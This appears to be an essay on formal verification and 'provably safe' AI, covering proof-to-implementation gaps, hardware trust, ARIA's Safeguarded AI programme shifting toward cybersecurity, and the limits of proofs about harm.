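Safety engineers have long asked for evidence that the verified model matches the implemented system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this match as one of the main tests of formal evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Ammann raises a similar concern about organisations that exchange proofs. A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the product on sale.

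For software, this gap is closing. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86 processors. The two companies behind it believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Like the RISC-V proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, it doesn't rely on the compiler, and it covers a much more common type of processor.

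The machine code runs on a physical chip, which also has to be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of hardware. They point to a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to build up from simple components, such as sensors and memory, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering.

The most ambitious part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is a global standard under which powerful chips run only proof-carrying code. Without one, a dangerous AI system can run on a machine that doesn't require proofs, even if every theorem about the compliant machines is true. That problem is now harder to solve. The main page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme says that recent progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

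### Which safety claims a proof can support

A claim of provable safety is stronger the more of the requirement people can write down:

| Requirement | What people can state formally | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Nearly everything | An accurate model of the processor and operating system, and of how other programs use the code |
| Protocols and access control | Most of it, for a given kind of attacker | That nobody breaks the encryption, steals a password or tampers with the hardware |
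| Physical systems with known dynamics | Limits on quantities such as level, speed or distance | The equations, the size of disturbances and the accuracy of the sensors |
| "Does no harm" | Partial rules and proxies | What harm is, how people will behave, and everything else the system might affect |

AI has made the most difference so far in memory safety. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the world now needs ways to prove code free of bugs, since AI can find and exploit them so easily. The theorems about its 123 libraries are weaker than that, because they rule out crashes only for particular test programs. But this requirement is clear enough for a reader to tell what it leaves out.

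The case for protocols and access control is also good. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components held up against sustained attacks by expert testers. One of the systems was a helicopter with people on board. The claim covers resistance to attackers, not flight safety.

Proofs about physical systems vary in reliability. A proof about a tank or a power converter can be excellent if engineers have used measurements to establish the relevant equations and disturbances. Proofs about self-driving cars are much less reliable because the cars share the road with people. Dickson notes that their developers use formal methods to check parts of the software, but do not guarantee that the cars won't crash.

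The last row is a different kind of claim from the others. To prove that a program resists attack, people need to describe the program and what an attacker can do to it. To prove that the program does no harm, they also need to describe everything it might affect. Suppose a program sends only ordinary, permitted requests to a database on somebody else's computer, and one sequence of requests triggers an unknown bug that deletes the data. No description of the program alone could rule this out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a household robot that must clean rooms and ensure that "no harm comes to humans". The paper doesn't state that requirement formally, and nobody can prove that the robot meets it until someone does. People could still prove useful parts of it, such as a limit on how hard the robot's arm can push.

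### What research programmes now claim

ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest public test of these ideas. An older ARIA page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". In the original thesis of early 2024, ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. By April 2025, nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

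In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. It redirected the £18 million set aside for this to software tools for modelling and verification. ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and refocused the programme's applications on cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

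Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware and, later, control systems. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

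ARIA cancelled the second phase on physical systems before anyone could test the original idea, so the change of plan is not evidence that the idea cannot work. ARIA says it still believes in the vision. But the claims have moved up the table, from AI systems that act safely in the world to software that resists attack. Theoretical work on the harder problem continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams developing languages for world models that "soundly over approximate" reality, meaning that the models allow for everything that can happen and possibly more. Such a model would satisfy the third premise by definition. The mathematicians can make sure that a simplified model allows everything a more detailed one does, but someone still has to compare the detailed model with the world.

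Ammann's thesis states that, as AI takes over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write and audit specifications, with tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another part concerns who should decide what risks are acceptable, which no proof can settle.

Other groups have also moved towards security. The newsletter that used to cover guaranteed safe AI announced in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) that it would focus more explicitly on AI security. *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, written by the programming-language researcher Alcides Fonseca in November 2026, lists several companies working on verification. Harmonic is using its prover Aristotle to verify software and hardware, SF-Tensor is formalizing the language of Nvidia's chips in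 Lean, and a new company, &Truth, plans to prove AI-written software correct. These are plans and early results about code. As Fonseca describes them, none of the three companies promises that an AI system will be harmless.

People can claim too much even for code. In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus discussed in *The proof is in the spec* a popular post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software toolkits in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcomed the fixes but pointed out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tegmark has argued in *Provably Safe AI* that general AI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell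 drugs without them. A regulator who adopted that rule would have to ask for the evidence behind the world model as well as the proof, since a developer could otherwise meet any limit by leaving the dangerous processes out of the model.
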